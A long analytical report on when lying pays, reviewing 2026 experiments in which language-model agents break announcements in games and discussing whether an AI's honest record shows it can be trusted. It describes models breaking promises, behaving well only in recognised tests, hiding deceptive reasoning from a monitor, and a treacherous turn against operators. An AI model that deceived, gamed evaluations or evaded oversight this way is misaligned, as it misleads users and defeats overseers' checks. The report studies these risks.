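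These figures describe what politicians say but don't show why voters believe them. Lewandowsky and colleagues leave open whether supporters accept false claims because they value sincerity. People may think a claim is true in essence even if the details are wrong. Some survey answers may also express loyalty rather than belief. In one experiment, 26% of highly educated Trump supporters picked a photograph of his inauguration as showing the larger crowd, although the photograph of Barack Obama's showed more people. However, false beliefs about the 2020 election persisted under conditions that usually reduce such answers.

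The listener's incentives may matter too. A client who believes false praise loses money, and a babbler that ignores a true alarm may lose its life. But a voter who believes a false claim loses very little personally, since one vote seldom changes an election. She may also care more about whether a politician shares her aims than whether his statements are accurate, and she can still learn his aims from an inaccurate statement.

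### Why the findings differ

The clearest difference between the cases is whether receivers find out about the lies. In the trust game, participants found out about each lie within the round, and the liar never fully regained their trust. In the Max Planck simulations, agents had only one another's opinions to go on, and a constant liar could become the most respected of them. For a liar to lose influence, receivers must also connect the lie with the liar. Babblers can detect a false alarm as easily as vervets can, but a drongo that deceives them escapes the consequences by changing its call.

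*Noise* weakens feedback because a liar can pass off a false statement as bad luck. Of these conditions, Kurvers and colleagues varied only noise directly, and their strategic adviser did best when the draws were hardest to predict. The comparisons between animals, laboratory games and politics are much less certain because they differ in many ways at once.

Rivalry between advisers changes who has something to lose by lying. The strategic adviser in Kurvers and colleagues' study behaves as the honesty condition predicts, telling the truth to protect his influence when he has it and risking contradicting the evidence when he doesn't. However, the honest adviser in the study could not answer back. A real rival who could prove that the challenger was contradicting the evidence would have good reason to do so.

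The effect of exposing a speaker's false claims depends on what his listeners want from him. He loses influence if they want accuracy, but he may lose none if they want loyalty, sincerity or a voice against whoever is in charge.

A client who wants accurate advice can write down what each adviser predicted, including advisers she didn't follow, and compare their whole records instead of reacting to her latest loss. She should pay particular attention to what an adviser said while she was ignoring him, because he had the least to lose by lying then.

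## What do AI agents do when lying pays?

In 2022 researchers at Meta published CICERO, an AI system that combined a language model with strategic planning. It played the negotiation game Diplomacy about as well as people do. The researchers trained it to be largely honest, but a 2024 survey by Peter Park and colleagues described a game in which it promised to defend one player and arranged with another to attack them.

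Experiments published in 2026 tested general-purpose language models. The most recent were GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Developers have since released newer models, so the figures below describe only the versions tested. Most of the experiments compare what an agent says it will do with what it then does.

### Promises the models did not choose

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, gave nine models the rules of six well-known games for three to five players. They told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its actual move. The models played each game once and were told to maximize their own outcome. On average, they departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios.

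This is not a rate of lying in this report's sense, because Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same choices. The models didn't choose their words, so they couldn't have said anything they believed to be false and could only keep or break promises made in their name.

Some of those promises were not worth keeping. In one scenario, the model is one of three fishermen sharing a lake. If they catch more than nine fish in total, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. The other two have announced catches of four each, and the model has announced two. By catching one instead, the model would break its promise but save the lake and earn 1 rather than 0. Models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when they could gain by doing so without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when their gain would come at the group's expense.

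A model could produce many of these results by ignoring its announcement. In the Diner's Dilemma, friends split a restaurant bill equally, and each does better by ordering the expensive dish whatever the others order. A player who always ordered it would break every promise to order the cheap dish, which is half of its assigned promises. In the Public Goods game, each player contributes between zero and five tokens to a shared pool and does best by contributing none. A player who always contributed none would break five promises in six, or 83%. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini both broke exactly 50% of their promises in the first game and 83% in the second.

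Shi and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.1, judge the explanations that accompanied 20,428 broken promises. The last two columns below are percentages of each model's broken promises, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Promises broken | Explanation never mentions the announcement | Explanation openly admits breaking it or reasons strategically about announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
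| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 39% | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 83% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 45% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | 42% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 26% | 34% |
| Qwen3-235B | 57% | 19% | 40% |
| GPT-5-nano | 56% | 81% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54% | 47% | 17% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29% | 59% | 5% |

The paper concludes that most of the models break promises without showing any awareness of it, but the counts are more mixed. About half of the explanations never mention the announcement, and 45% of those come from GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. For five of the nine models, most explanations at least acknowledge a change from the announcement.

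If a model's reasoning doesn't mention something, that is also only weak evidence that the model failed to notice it. The researchers asked only for brief reasoning, and some developers filter the reasoning that outsiders can see. A model's explanation can even contradict its move. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-30B argued for keeping its promise to catch no fish, but its recorded catch was five.

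### Plans, announcements and moves

In a later experiment, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let the models choose their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, an agent first wrote a private plan for its announcement and move. It then read the announcements of the agents before it, made its own, and chose its move. Afterwards, every agent saw all the moves and payoffs and rated the others' trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and these ratings went into its instructions for the next round. The experiment produced about 126,000 agent-rounds.

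When all five agents ran on the same model, honesty depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 broke 15% of its announcements in the Weakest Link game and 97% in the Diner's Dilemma. Llama 4 Maverick broke between 10% in the Tragedy of the Commons (the fishing game) and 99% in the El Farol Bar game. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in Weakest Link and 62% in the Volunteer's Dilemma. The table gives the share of announcements that agents broke in the first and tenth rounds.

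| Game | Source of conflict | GPT-5.2 | Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Everyone shares the cost of an expensive order | 90% → 92% | 96% → 98% | 100% → 21% |
| El Farol Bar | Going out pays only if fewer than half go | 46% → 43% | 100% → 99% | 39% → 27% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Too large a total catch ruins everyone | 86% → 71% | 31% → 7% | 95% → 41% |
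| Volunteer's Dilemma | One player must give up a gain, or those who refuse lose heavily | 10% → 33% | 98% → 70% | 60% → 58% |
| Public Goods | Each player gains by letting others contribute | 97% → 5% | 89% → 90% | 100% → 8% |
| Weakest Link | Effort is costly, and the lowest effort sets the reward | 57% → 11% | 72% → 10% | 0% → 0% |

The Claude agents kept their promises of maximum effort in every round of Weakest Link, which fits the theory of cheap talk. Everyone does best if all five agents make the maximum effort, so an agent who promises it and is believed has no reason to break the promise.

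A promise to order the cheap dish is much less credible. If all five diners order it, each earns 3, but one who switches to the expensive dish earns 6.8 and the others earn 1.8 each. If all five order the expensive dish, each earns 2. The GPT-5.2 agents nearly always promised the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. Each earned 2 in every round, and their trust in one another averaged 1.17 out of 5. Like the habitual liar in the adviser example, they made the same promise whatever they intended, and nobody acted on it.

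The Claude agents also all broke their announcements in the first round. Only 6% did so in the second round, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. They kept ordering the expensive dish and earning about 2, but most had started to announce that they would order it. Their trust in one another rose from 1.00 to 2.92, although none of them had become more cooperative. They lost nothing by telling the truth, because their false promises had not persuaded anyone to order the cheap dish.

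GPT-5.2 became honest in a similar way in the Public Goods game, where it contributed almost nothing throughout. But as the share of announcements Claude broke in that game fell from 100% to 8%, its average contribution rose from zero to about two tokens out of five.

Other groups never improved. GPT-5.2 broke at least 90% of its announcements in every round of the Diner's Dilemma. Llama broke at least 95% in every round of that game and the El Farol Bar game, and at least 83% in Public Goods. GPT-5.2 got worse in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Shi and colleagues suggest that it learned to rely on other agents to volunteer.

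Llama's false announcements are hard to explain by self-interest. In the Diner's Dilemma, its agents announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, so they earned 2.99 on average, more than GPT-5.2 or Claude. In the El Farol game, an agent that goes to the bar earns 10 if no more than two of the five agents go, and loses 5 otherwise. Saying "I'm going" might keep rivals away, but an agent can profit from that only if it then goes. The Llama agents nearly always said they were going and then stayed at home, earning 0.01 on average.

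### When agents disagree about what an announcement means

Some groups mixed two models. In the Diner's Dilemma, one Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned an average of 0.82 per round, while the others earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02, while the others earned 2.62. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Announcing last, after hearing everyone else, lowered the Llama agent's earnings to 0.23 among GPT-5.2 agents and −0.10 among Claude agents.

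Shi and colleagues attribute these losses to differences in how the models treat announcements. In their account, Llama treats a promise to order the cheap dish as binding and orders the cheap dish in return, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat the promise as non-binding and order whatever gives them the highest payoff.

The details fit this explanation only loosely. Llama's orders matched the other agents' announcements 52% of the time among GPT-5.2 agents and 55% among Claude agents, little better than a coin toss. Llama agents also ordered the cheap dish when they played only with copies of themselves and everyone announced the expensive one, so they might have lost money through a habit of ordering cheaply, whether or not they believed anyone. And when two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned 2.85 more per round than the GPT-5.2 agents. The experiment is better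 evidence that researchers can't predict how a mixed group will behave from how each model behaves alone.

Groups of Claude and GPT-5.2 agents had no such losers. They all ordered the expensive dish and earned about 2, but their honesty depended on which model was in the majority. When one GPT-5.2 agent announced first in a group with four Claude agents, it broke 21% of its announcements and the Claude agents broke 10% of theirs. With one Claude agent and four GPT-5.2 agents, the Claude agent broke 44% and the GPT-5.2 agents broke 66%.

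In the El Farol game, a single Claude agent did well by disbelieving the four Llama agents it played with. They nearly always announced that they were going to the bar and then stayed at home. Claude would have stayed at home too if it had believed them, but it rated their trustworthiness at close to 1 out of 5. It earned 7.40 per round when it announced first, while they earned about 0.04.

### Did the models plan to deceive, or fail to notice?

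The two papers seem to disagree about what happens before a model breaks a promise. *When Agents Lie* reports that in more than 90% of the broken announcements in the most deceptive groups, the agent acted as it had privately planned. A typical agent planned to order the expensive dish, announced the cheap one, and then ordered the expensive one. But about half of the explanations in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* don't mention the promise.

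The difference in method can explain this. In the repeated games, the researchers asked each agent what it would do and say before it spoke, then showed it this plan when it made its announcement and when it chose its move. An agent that meant to mislead the others therefore had to write a plan that revealed its intent. In the one-shot games, the researchers supplied the announcement and asked only for a move and a short reason. A model could give a good reason, such as the number of fish the lake could still support, without discussing the promise.

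The repeated games measure what a model writes when asked about its announcement, and the one-shot games measure what it writes without being asked. A model that can describe and carry out a plan to mislead others may still not mention its promise when it explains a move. Neither result shows what computation produced the move. Shi and colleagues describe the planning as self-reported because a written plan may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

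Even in the repeated games, some broken announcements were unplanned. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 had planned to break its word in only 4.5% of the cases where it did so. Usually it announced what it had planned and then did something else after hearing the others.

### Building trust before a betrayal

A longer deception requires an agent to behave well first. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, looked for this in The Resistance: Avalon, a game in which some players secretly belong to an evil team. Players discuss and vote on who goes on each mission. Good players must support the missions they join, but evil players can secretly sabotage them. The good team needs three successful missions out of five, but still loses if an evil player correctly identifies Merlin, a good player who knows who is evil.

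All the agents ran on GPT-5.1. In the main series, the same five agents played 50 games in a row and kept notes on one another. After each game, they learned everyone's role and received new roles at random. By the 20th game, the notes contained 76 favorable descriptions of the agent Alice and only 29 of Eve. In the games that followed, the two agents with the best reputations joined approved missions 46% more often than the two with the worst. The difference was still 38% after Ellawela excluded cases where agents had picked themselves.

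This shows that reputations affected decisions, but not that the agents deserved them. The agents were copies of one model, so none was inherently more honest than the others, and an agent's role in one game did not predict its role in the next. An agent could have gained a better reputation by receiving good roles more often by chance. In the 35th game, the agent called Bob warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap" if a trusted player had become evil.

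Memory may still have helped the good team. Across groups of five to ten players, the evil team won 40 of 60 games with memory and 48 of 60 matching games without it, though that difference is small enough to be chance.

Ellawela also varied how much reasoning GPT-5.1 did before it acted. Its reasoning time averaged 7.5 seconds per decision at low effort and 107 seconds at high effort. An evil player often benefits from letting the first mission succeed, because only two players go on it in a five-player game and sabotage immediately puts both under suspicion. Evil players let early missions succeed in 9 of 12 games (75%) at medium or high effort, compared with 27 of 76 other five-player games (36%) at low effort.

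These players behaved like the enemy in Sobel's model, who gives good advice until a lie is worth more. If effort made no difference and the games were independent, a gap this large in the same direction would arise only about 1% of the time. But agents with memory carried notes from one game to the next, so the games were not independent. The effect also didn't grow steadily with effort, since players used the strategy in five of six games at medium effort and four of six at high effort. Evil players also had instructions to deceive the others while appearing trustworthy, so the result is evidence of how well a model deceives when asked to, but little evidence of whether it would choose to.

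### A public record that did not reduce false statements

If agents protect their reputations, they should make fewer false statements when others can see their record. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 agents running on GPT-5-mini. The agents built up industry and armies, attacked their neighbors and drew on a shared natural environment. Everyone lost if they used up the environment. In some versions, each agent announced whom, if anyone, it would attack on the next turn.

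When agents hadn't been given permission to lie, 44% of their announcements didn't match what they did next. The figure rose to 65% when the researchers told them they were allowed to lie. Most mismatches were bluffs, in which an agent threatened an attack and didn't carry it out, or diversions, in which it attacked someone other than the target it had named. Only 0.4% to 2% of announcements were promises of peace followed by an attack.

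The 44% probably overstates how often the agents lied. Bhandary and colleagues compared announcements only with later actions, so they would count it as a lie if an agent sincerely planned to attack one neighbor but switched targets on the next turn because another had become weaker. The increase to 65% when agents were permitted to lie is better evidence of deliberate deception, because permission to lie doesn't give an agent new reasons to change its mind.

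In some versions, agents could also see how truthful each neighbor had been. The overall rate of false announcements stayed about the same in these versions, although broken promises of peace became even rarer. The group also did better. Without permission to lie, the average survival rate rose from 26% to 32%, and the share of the environment left at the end rose from 40% to 54%. With permission, survival rose from 40% to 47% and the share left rose from 46% to 61%.

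One explanation is that the record did more to help receivers than to deter bluffing. An agent that knows which neighbors bluff can ignore their threats, even if they keep bluffing. Being disbelieved may also hurt a bluffer too little to make it stop, since it can still attack without warning. The experiment did not test this explanation directly and included few simulations.

### Vague statements instead of lies

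Agents can also mislead others without saying anything clearly false. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of Among Us with agents based on Llama 3.2, an older model. In this game, a few impostors secretly kill the other players, who meet to discuss their suspicions and vote on whom to eject. Another model, Gemini, classed 91.2% of the deceptive statements as equivocation, such as saying "I was near Storage earlier" without saying what happened there, and 2.2% as outright falsehoods.

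Like Mary's answer about Valentino, an equivocation can deceive without being a lie. It is also less risky, because it makes no false claim that anyone could disprove. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages direct falsehoods but still allows vagueness.

It is less clear that the agents chose vagueness as a strategy. Equivocation didn't reliably predict which side won. It was more common in games with more ejections, which could mean that impostors became evasive under pressure, but those games also had more meetings to speak in. Of all statements, from impostors and innocent players alike, 98% were suggestions about what to do, such as checking a particular room. A model that talks this way in every role may sound evasive without trying to hide anything.

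### Strategic reasoning or something simpler?

The strongest evidence of strategic reasoning is that the same model behaved differently when its incentives changed. In the first round, before seeing any results, Claude Opus 4.6 kept all its promises in the Weakest Link game, where the agents' interests coincide, and broke all of them in the Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods, where those interests conflict. A general tendency to tell the truth or to lie can't explain that difference. Charness's students also kept their word far more often in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma.

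Imitation could also produce this pattern, because these are textbook games. A model may have learned from published discussions that diners order the expensive dish and that teams should aim for full effort. Researchers could distinguish imitation from reasoning about incentives by keeping a familiar story but changing the payoffs so that the usual answer is wrong. Only a model that was reasoning this way would then change its behavior. None of these experiments did this, but Llama's unprofitable falsehoods suggest that at least one model was not maximizing its payoff.

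Instructions can also affect how often models lie. Giving GPT-5-mini permission to lie raised its rate of false announcements by 21 percentage points. Shi and colleagues caution that even the move towards honesty in their repeated games could reflect rules of thumb that depend on the prompt, rather than learning. But in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' study, telling the model advisers to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference. A rate of deception measured with one set of instructions may therefore be a poor predictor of how often the same model will deceive in another job.

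The experiments provide evidence that some models can carry out a simple deception and often break their word when they gain from it. There is much less evidence that they weigh a lie's immediate benefit against the later loss of credibility, as a selective liar must. The agents in *When Agents Lie* had little basis for that calculation, because their instructions didn't include the number of rounds left. The evil players in Avalon came closest to making it, but the evidence comes from only a dozen games, and they had been instructed to deceive.

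The honesty condition suggests a more direct test. Researchers could vary how likely the game is to continue and how likely others are to discover a lie, and tell the agents both probabilities. A selective liar would lie less as either probability rose and save its lies for the largest gains. A model that lied equally often regardless of these probabilities would be lying out of habit, even if its written plans appeared strategic.

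## Does a record of honesty show that an advanced agent can be trusted?

A selective liar will have the same perfect record as an honest agent if it has not yet had a chance to gain more from a lie than its reputation is worth. People deciding how far to rely on an advanced AI agent may have little evidence besides its record, so they need to know whether good behavior so far is a reason to expect the same when the stakes are much higher.

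### Why self-interest might be enough

The case for trust need not assume anything about the agent's character. The honesty condition compares the gain from a lie with the value of future trust, whatever the agent ultimately wants. It applies equally to an agent that wants to cure diseases and one that wants to fill the world with paper clips, as long as each needs other people's cooperation. An AI agent may also expect far more dealings than a human adviser, which would give it more to lose.

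*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI systems that are at least as capable as people and have conflicting goals. In its example, each enforceable trade between people and an AI earns each side 3. An AI that launches a surprise attack gains 5,000 once and has nobody left to trade with. A peaceful AI has earned more than 5,000 after 1,667 trades.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and suggest that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But with a discount factor of δ, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3/(1 − δ), which is less than 5,000 unless δ is at least 0.9994. With these payoffs, the AI does better by attacking at once if it discounts each successive trade by more than 0.06%, whether because it is impatient or because it thinks each trade could be the last.

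Institutions can offset some of an agent's impatience by increasing the penalty for lying. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model markets where AI agents win business through their ratings, and consider requiring each agent to put up a deposit that it forfeits for misconduct. If the adviser has a discount factor of 0.95 and his client catches half of his lies, a deposit worth 10 ordinary decisions raises the largest lie he refuses from one worth 2.85 decisions to one worth 7.85. But a large deposit can also make honest work more expensive.

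*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that AI models already track reputation and reciprocate strategically, and that this ability seems to grow as their reasoning improves. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to govern agents through their reputations, but it also means that an agent may behave well only as long as it has an incentive to.

### What a thousand passed tests can show

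Bayes' rule gives the weight that a good record deserves. It is easiest to apply here in the form of odds:

odds of honest to opportunistic after the tests = odds before × P(record | honest) / P(record | opportunistic)

If both types would produce the same record, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change.

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, give the example of a company that tests an AI coding assistant on 1,000 tasks before using it for 10,000 real ones. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant would like to plant security flaws in the code. An honest assistant passes every test. How much a perfect record shows depends on how an opportunistic assistant behaves in the tests:

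| How often an opportunistic agent misbehaves in tests | Chance that it passes all 1,000 | Probability that an agent with a perfect record is honest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 100 | 0.004% | 99.996% |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 37% | 73% |
| 1 time in 10,000 | 90% | 52% |
| Never | 100% | 50% |

In the first row, misbehavior is a fixed habit, like a fault in a machine. The second row shows roughly what a strategic agent would choose if it couldn't tell tests from real tasks and gained nothing from honest work. Testing is still valuable in that case, since it catches the agent 63% of the time and forces it to be so cautious that, if it gets through, it plants only about ten flaws in 10,000 tasks. The agent in the last row recognizes the tests, so it passes however many it is given and the company learns nothing from the results.

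An agent can produce the result in the last row without recognizing every test. Suppose that 1% of real tasks contain something that could never appear in a test, such as news of events after the testing ended. Kovařík and colleagues show that an opportunistic agent can then do best by behaving perfectly until it sees such a sign. It would pass every test, however many were added, and misbehave in about 100 of the 10,000 real tasks.

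An agent that can't tell whether it is being tested can usually still tell how much is at stake. If an opportunistic adviser's reputation is worth 5.7 ordinary decisions to him, he will pass a thousand tests that each offer him a gain of 1, just as an honest adviser would. To expose him, the client has to offer a larger gain that he believes could be real. If a lie would gain him 20 in reality and nothing in a test, and he would lose his reputation either way, he lies only if he thinks there is at least a 29% chance that the offer is real. Perrault and Wilder found in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) that some recent models often remark that they are in a test, which makes their good behavior in tests weaker evidence of how they would behave elsewhere.

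Passing a convincing test of this kind would be strong evidence of honesty. If honest agents always pass and nine out of ten opportunistic agents fail, passing once raises the probability that an agent is honest from 50% to 91%. But nobody can safely offer an agent a real chance at the largest prizes, such as control of a country's computer networks. Tests involving those prizes have to be fake, and a more capable agent is more likely to notice.

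Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a general version of this limit. If a model's behavior can depend on signs that someone is evaluating it, then passing any finite set of tests shows only that it behaves well under those tests, and some models that pass may behave badly elsewhere. Testing is still useful because a failed test reveals a fault.

### The treacherous turn

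The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the most serious form of this problem in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In an excerpt titled *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, researchers test an AI in a closed environment. Its behavior improves as they make it more intelligent, so they release it. The AI cooperated while it was weak, but once it is strong enough, it pursues its own goals without warning, which Bostrom calls a *treacherous turn*.

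The enemy in Sobel's model also behaves well before he deceives, but he waits for an important decision, whereas Bostrom's AI waits until it is strong enough to do without trust. Sobel's enemy has to weigh what he gains by lying against the influence he will lose. An AI that can no longer be stopped has no use for that influence, so the threat that keeps a selective liar honest would not deter it when a lie would do the most harm.

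A safety record that improves as AI systems get smarter does not show that an advanced agent can be trusted, because a capable opportunist would also make fewer mistakes and would better understand why it should behave well for now. Early AI systems cause accidents through incompetence, so the smarter ones among them really are safer, and Bostrom expects people to conclude that this trend will continue.

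The turn may come in stages. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes between when an agent can stop its operators from shutting it down or changing its goals and when it can take what it wants by force. An agent that could resist its operators but not yet take what it wanted by force would no longer have to seem friendly to survive, but it might keep trading with people because it still gained from trade.

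In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy, and for years it does this by being helpful and making money. Then it becomes intelligent enough to see that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Its earlier behavior was sincere, so even a perfect lie detector would have found nothing wrong. But that behavior showed only what the AI would do with the options it had at the time.

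Danaher, a legal scholar, compares Bostrom's reasoning to skeptical theism, the view that people can't infer from seemingly pointless suffering that God has no good reason to allow it. On both views, people can conclude little about a far superior mind's purposes from what they observe. If even good behavior is consistent with an AI being secretly hostile, it may seem that nothing the AI did could count in its favor.

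Bayes' rule answers part of this objection. If honest and opportunistic agents are equally likely to produce a record, that record doesn't change the odds that an agent is opportunistic, so it isn't evidence of treachery either. Someone who put those odds at 1% should still put them at 1% after a thousand uninformative tests. Evidence can also count in the agent's favor if an opportunist would have been less likely to produce it. The treacherous turn argument is about which evidence to collect, and it doesn't establish how likely such a turn is.

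### How AI agents differ from human advisers

Several features of AI agents change the terms of the honesty condition, some towards honesty and some away from it.

Skill at judging when a lie is safe makes lying more attractive. In the earlier example of an agent with 100 temptations, judging 90% of them correctly left it 14 worse off than if it had never lied. At 99%, it would be 16.6 better off and would tell fewer than one damaging lie on average, instead of eight, so its record would contain less evidence against it. Kovařík and colleagues describe an agent that can serve its own goals in ways that an evaluator can't distinguish from good work, so it never needs to take a risk that the evaluator could detect.

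Having many copies usually gives an agent more reason to be honest, if the copies share one reputation. Suppose clients will abandon all 1,000 copies of an agent if they catch one of them lying. If the copies care about one another's business, a copy that lies alone risks 1,000 times as much future income as an agent with no copies would, for the same gain. If all the copies lie on the same day, their total gain is also 1,000 times as large, but they are much more likely to be caught. If clients have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of discovering each lie, they have a 63% chance of discovering at least one. But the threat of losing clients doesn't deter a joint betrayal that would leave the copies with no further need for clients, and copies that work well together are better able to carry one out.

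It is hard to predict whether a model will care what happens to its copies. In Perrault and Wilder's simulation, models earned credits to pay their running costs and were shut down if they ran out. GPT Sol 5.6 often accepted its own shutdown if a "continuation" of itself would gain 10,000 credits. It almost never did so when the prompt used the word "fork" for the same copy.

An agent that expects to be replaced by a successor has a shorter horizon, which makes lying more attractive. Suppose an agent gives advice once a week and expects to be replaced after about six months. Even if it is perfectly patient and clients always detect lies, it will tell any lie worth more than about 7.5 ordinary decisions.

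The effect reverses if the successor inherits both the agent's reputation and its goals. The agent then has reason to protect a reputation that only its successor will use, but it can also wait much longer for a prize. Bostrom suggests that such an AI might deliberately malfunction in some reassuring way, so that the engineers who took it apart would trust the next one more.

Searchable records make honesty a better strategy because they raise the chance that a lie is discovered and make it harder for the liar to find clients who haven't heard about it. Investigators can also re-examine stored logs years later with better tools. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes a system that gives each agent a single identity, so that ratings from different observers accumulate.

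A record deters lying only if the agent can't leave it behind. Suppose an adviser with δ = 0.95 can reappear under a new name after a lie and win back clients' trust within five rounds. If detection is certain, the largest gain from lying that he would refuse then falls from 5.7 to about 1.3. Gatta and colleagues warn that public transaction histories don't solve this problem where new identities are cheap. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied a public registry of AI agents on three blockchains. Most of the registered identities were placeholders rather than working agents, and ratings manipulation through fake identities was widespread on all three.

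*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) argues that reputation can't govern language-model agents. It lists eight conditions that a reputation system needs, including a lasting identity, continuity of behavior and sensitivity to punishment. An AI agent can fail the first two because its operator can replace the model, the instructions or the memory behind a name. Ratings earned with one combination may therefore be a poor guide to how the next will behave. The paper also argues that an agent whose model doesn't change during use can't learn from punishment. This argument is less convincing, because deterrence requires only that an agent foresee a loss and take it into account.

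Researchers can also partly read a model's internal workings, which nobody can do with a human adviser. This favors honesty because it raises the chance of catching a lie, and it might reveal an opportunist before it has told one. Suppose a tool clears 90% of honest agents but only 20% of opportunistic ones. If an agent initially has a 50% probability of being honest, being cleared raises that to 82%. Uninformative tests would leave it at 50%, however many the agent passed. Gauthier's argument for an honest disposition depended on people being able to see one another's intentions, and AI agents might come closer to that than strangers do.

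But a tool may become less accurate once an agent knows about it. Kovařík and colleagues think that advanced agents might learn to defeat such tools, though this may be harder than passing ordinary tests. They cite a case in which OpenAI penalized a model for showing deceptive reasoning, and the model eventually learned to hide the signs while continuing the behavior. If developers train an agent until a tool stops flagging deception, the agent may have become honest, or it may have learned to evade the tool.

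### When trust is worth less to the agent

A self-interested agent has less reason to be honest as it gains power, because other people's trust is worth less to it. If the value of being believed falls from 0.3 to 0.03 per round, the largest gain from lying that the agent will forgo falls to a tenth of what it was. A more powerful agent can also gain more from a successful deception.

Salib and Goldstein illustrate the change with a war over resources. If war would destroy 20% of the resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each expects to get 40% by fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than 40%. But if an AI were 95% sure to win and war would destroy only 5%, it would expect to get about 90% by fighting, and people could offer it little that was better.

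They argue that an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful before it was better off fighting people than staying at peace. It would need cheap weapons that left resources intact and worked before people could destroy anything in response. Even if it did every job better than people, it might still gain from trade, because each job it left to them would free its time and computing power for something more valuable. But they accept that an AI with no limits on its time or computing power would have no reason to cooperate. Trade could also stop benefiting the AI before then, for example if its growth depended on energy that people needed to survive.

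The historical evidence they cite can't show where that point lies. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, but neither group could expect to gain as large an advantage in strength over the other as an advanced AI might gain over people.

Like the adviser who hopes for one very large prize, an agent that expects to become powerful has a special reason to behave well until then. It may need people's trust to get the necessary computers, money and access. It could therefore behave best shortly before it stops needing anyone.

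### Three things trust might mean

Hu and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on expectations about its ability, benevolence and integrity. A person who makes herself more vulnerable has to expect more of the other party. "This agent can be trusted" can mean at least three things.

A long record of honesty is good evidence that an agent is reliable on small matters. The client doesn't need to know why the agent has behaved well, because honest and opportunistic agents both tell the truth when little is at stake. She can expect the same honesty on similar tasks as long as her checks remain as good and the agent doesn't think the relationship is about to end.

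A record of honesty may mean that the agent is reliable while it needs people. The argument from self-interest supports this only while the gain from lying stays below some limit, and the record doesn't show where that limit is. An agent that has refused a thousand lies worth 1 might tell one worth 6, or it might hold out until it was offered 600. To estimate the limit, the client has to look at the agent's circumstances: how likely she is to catch it lying, how long it expects to operate, whether it can change its name, and what it could gain without her help.

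Saying that an agent can be trusted may also mean that it would be reliable even if it no longer needed anyone. Self-interest gives no reason to expect this, and an ordinary record gives very little, because everything in it happened while the agent still depended on people. Only an agent whose honesty doesn't depend on self-interest would remain honest. People who give an agent powers they can't take back are trusting it in this sense, whether or not they realize it.

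### Could training produce an honest agent?

Developers train agents rather than picking them at random from a mix of honest and opportunistic ones, and they can reward honesty over far more examples than any parent or employer could. An agent trained this way might be so averse to lying that no prize would tempt it. If training made an agent 95% likely to be honest, that probability would still be 95% after any number of tests that both types would pass.

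The 95% is hard to justify. Training rewards answers that seem honest to the grader. An opportunistic agent that expected its developers to alter it for misbehaving would also give those answers, so training can fail to distinguish it from an honest agent for the same reason that testing can.

Selection can produce this kind of behavior even in things that don't reason, so it doesn't require a plan to deceive. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers evolved digital organisms and tried to eliminate those that reproduced quickly by measuring their reproduction rates in test episodes. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly in the tests and quickly the rest of the time. The experiment doesn't show that training a language model has the same result.

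Evidence of an honest disposition has to come from situations where the two types would act differently. Perrault and Wilder created some by changing only the incentives. The models they tested chose how to divide credits and tasks between themselves and another model. In some versions, the models learned that future partners would see their choices. GPT Sol 5.6 and GLM 5.3 then became more generous in several ways, as one would expect of agents that care about their reputations.

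Claude Fable 5.1 hardly changed. It already valued another model's credits as highly as its own, and would accept its own shutdown to keep the other model running. Perrault and Wilder conclude that its cooperation was mostly not a means to another end. An honest type should show this pattern, but the experiment measured generosity rather than truthfulness. Claude was also so generous at the start that publicity could hardly have increased its generosity. When told in the prompt of an evaluation scored by average credits, Claude began to favor its own copies. Perrault and Wilder warn that current models' dispositions change easily with how a task is framed.

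The same method could be applied to truthfulness by varying the chance that a lie is discovered, as in the test for selective lying described earlier. An honest agent would tell the truth equally often whatever the chance. An opportunistic agent would do the same if it suspected a trap, so the experiment's reliability would depend on how well the test was disguised.

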